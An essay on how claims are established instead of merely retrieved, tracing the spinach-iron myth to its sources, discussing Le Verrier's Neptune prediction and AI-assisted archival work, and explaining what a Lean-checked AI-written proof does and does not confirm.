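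Bender had written only that the fame of spinach "appears to have been" based on a misplaced decimal point. Rekdal (2014) argues in *Academic Urban Legends* that the legend began when Hamblin stated this suggestion as fact. Hamblin believed he had read the story in *Reader's Digest*, but according to *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, Rekdal found that the magazine printed it eight years after Hamblin's article. A writer for McGill University admits that he trusted Bender's account because of Bender's reputation and took Hamblin's article as confirmation. Hamblin's version probably came from Bender's through some forgotten article, so the two amounted to one source.

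In 2015 Joachim Dagg found a real decimal error in a published figure for the iron in butter beans, not spinach. The error appeared in a 1939 paper in *Science*. A journal printed a correction the next year, right after a note on oxalic acid in spinach and other vegetables. Dagg suggests that Bender, or the colleague who told him the story, mixed up the two items. This is a reasonable guess, but the journal page would look the same if Bender's memory had failed in some other way.

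The best evidence against the decimal story comes from older texts. Mielewczik and Moll (2016), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, searched newspapers, encyclopedias and scientific works in several languages. The earliest analysis of iron in spinach they found was a small table published in 1846 by Louis Saalmüller, a student. In 1852 the physiologist Jacob Moleschott called spinach rich in iron in an unsigned encyclopedia article. The usual versions of the story date the decimal error to 1870 or the 1890s, but an error from either date can't have started a belief that was already in print in 1852.

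Mielewczik and Moll found other possible causes of confusion. One early table had a footnote saying that the chemist had analyzed undried plants, but later reports of the same analysis said the plants were air-dried. Other tables listed iron oxide or iron phosphate, which readers could mistake for pure iron.

These documents don't rule out that a misplaced decimal point strengthened the belief later. The handbook's 445 milligrams came from a 1909 paper by the chemist Haensel, which gave the iron content of dried spinach as 0.445 percent. Moving the decimal point one place gives 44.5 milligrams, very close to the measurements of 1938 and 2009. A writing error could have caused the excess, but so could a faulty method. New measurements show that Haensel's figure was wrong, but finding out why would probably require his laboratory notes.

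Documents can settle some questions much more directly. In many versions of the story, Popeye's creator, E. C. Segar, chose spinach for its iron. In the comic strip of July 3, 1932, Popeye says he eats it for its vitamin A. Sutton found no mention of iron in the hundreds of early strips he examined.

Tracing a claim can also lead to a source that gives no evidence for it. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, followed an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover through 76 academic articles to a 1987 publication that gave no evidence. The estimate may still be roughly right, but someone would have to survey lichen cover to find out.

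### Predictions that could have failed

In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be. Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, looked there with a telescope and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. The planets all stay near one great circle in the sky, so a planet placed at random along it would be that close about one time in 180 (2/360). If Le Verrier had said only that the planet was somewhere in a 60-degree stretch, a randomly placed planet would have been there one time in six, and finding Neptune there would have been much weaker evidence for his calculation.

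The discovery did not confirm everything in the calculation. Le Verrier thought the planet was about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, but the real figure is about 30. He later used similar reasoning to predict a planet to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers never found it.

The date of a prediction found in a text matters as much as its wording, because a writer who already knows the result can always produce a sentence that agrees with it. Someone who finds a successful prediction in an archive, or gets one from a vintage model, therefore has to check that no later information influenced the text.

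### Open questions in archives

Benjamin Breen has used current AI models on historical problems, and some of the answers are much easier to check than others. Codebreaking is the clearest case of an answer that can be checked. Breen describes how GPT-6 Astra deciphered a German Enigma message of July 10, 1941, that had resisted earlier attempts. A common version of the Enigma machine had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. By a rough estimate from information theory, each letter of a message rules out about eight in nine of the remaining wrong settings, because they no longer produce plausible German. About 22 letters are enough to rule out all the wrong settings, so decrypting a longer message with a wrong setting would almost certainly produce gibberish.

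Frode Weierud, who researches historical ciphers, doesn't know exactly how the model found the solution. It apparently found his announcement about related messages in the German federal archives, but he can't tell whether it accessed the archives' digitized collections or found the files elsewhere. Anyone with the setting can check the decipherment by running the message through a simulated Enigma machine, so this uncertainty doesn't weaken it.

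Breen also used the model to identify a French alchemical text that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. A historian can test this by comparing the passages, since unrelated texts would be unlikely to match in detail. The comparison does not show whether Newton worked from another copy or translation of the same text. Breen says only that the identification seems to be new.

It is harder to show that a text contains no code. The Elizabethan scholar John Dee owned a book in a language that his associate Edward Kelley claimed to receive from angels. Astra concluded that the book was almost entirely nonsense syllables. A readable message would have refuted this, but the lack of one could also mean that nobody has found the right key. The model therefore compared patterns of repetition in the book with Dee's diary, and concluded that Kelley had started repeating himself more after a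 certain date. We might expect this if Kelley was making up syllables and getting lazy, but a real message could also become repetitive.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, and so probably can't be done quickly. Before the release, a literature search would have found arguments on both sides but no proof. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), many experts had doubted the conjecture.

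Expert opinion would have been misleading on another of the problems. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation quickly if it could consult a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. The new proof shows that it can, though most experts had expected that it could not.

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A version of the proof in Lean, a computer language for mathematics, establishes the theorem.

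In Lean, an author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow, however persuasive the accompanying prose is. If the proof had a gap, the check would therefore almost certainly have failed. This is why people can rely on a proof that no one has yet understood, but they still have to confirm several things about it:

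- **The statement.** The code has to express the intended theorem. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.
- **The definitions.** If the code defines "prime" wrongly, a valid proof about "primes" establishes nothing about prime numbers.
- **The assumptions.** A theorem about even primes greater than 2 is easy to prove whatever it says, because there are no such numbers. An author can also assume results that nobody has proved in Lean. One way to avoid this is to formalize everything, as an OpenAI model did in June 2026 for a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that the code ran to 1.2 million lines and assumed only the axioms of mathematics.

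Checking the statement usually takes far less reading than checking the proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that an AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. The formal statement of an earlier, weaker result on the same subject is only nine lines long. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that this statement uses the definition of the Riemann zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for rigging.

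Leech and colleagues also report that only 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Checking a result without a Lean proof still requires mathematicians to read the argument.

On November 23, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture is that no formula-like sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any n × n grid of numbers, in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds every fixed power n^k,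 which equals exp(k log n).

The theorem doesn't apply to number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. There, addition and subtraction are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. A summary could easily omit this condition, and a reader who retrieved the claim from such a summary would get a false statement, even though the original proof is correct.

Both November proofs come with Lean versions. Aaronson expects critics to seize on small differences between the Lean code and the prose. Such differences matter if the code proves the wrong statement. Otherwise, the theorem holds even if the prose needs correcting.

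Proving VP ≠ VNP doesn't prove the more famous P ≠ NP, which says that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Aaronson says the new proof raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent. He has good reasons for that confidence, but P ≠ NP remains unproved.

### If every check is also a report

Hardly anyone who reads about these checks has carried them out. Readers learn from a table how much iron spinach contains, and from an announcement that Lean accepted a proof. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that much of what people know rests on evidence that they don't have and often couldn't evaluate. One of his examples was a physics paper with ninety-nine authors, who had to rely on one another's work. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), says that readers would need a billion dollars'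 worth of equipment to verify what he tells them about the antiproton. If people have to trust texts anyway, establishing a claim may seem to be only a longer form of retrieval.

Hardwig is right that readers can't avoid trusting other people, but it matters where the chain of trust ends. The iron figure in a table of nutrients may be copied from a handbook, which took it from a paper by a chemist who analyzed some spinach. If the spinach had contained ten times as much iron, the chemist would probably have reported a different number, and the number in the table would be different too. The decimal-point story traces back from websites to Hamblin, then to some forgotten article, then to Bender, who credited a Dutch professor named den Hartog. Sutton found no published work in which den Hartog made the claim, and nobody in the chain quotes the page with the misplaced point, so the story on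 the websites would be the same even if no such page had existed.

Writers can miscopy a figure even when the chain of citations ends in a measurement. If each of five writers copies a figure correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance that all five do so is about 77 percent (0.95⁵). Going back to the original paper avoids these errors. Careful copying doesn't help establish a claim if the chain never reaches a measurement or an original document.

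Readers often can't tell which kind of chain they are relying on, but they can look for signs. A report of a measurement should describe what the researchers measured, how and when, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Readers of a Lean proof can go further and run the checker themselves. They still have to trust the software and the computer, but not the author's word that the proof passed.

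A reader can judge whether a source deserves trust by checking a random sample of its claims. If one in ten figures in a handbook is wrong, checking thirty at random against the original measurements gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰).
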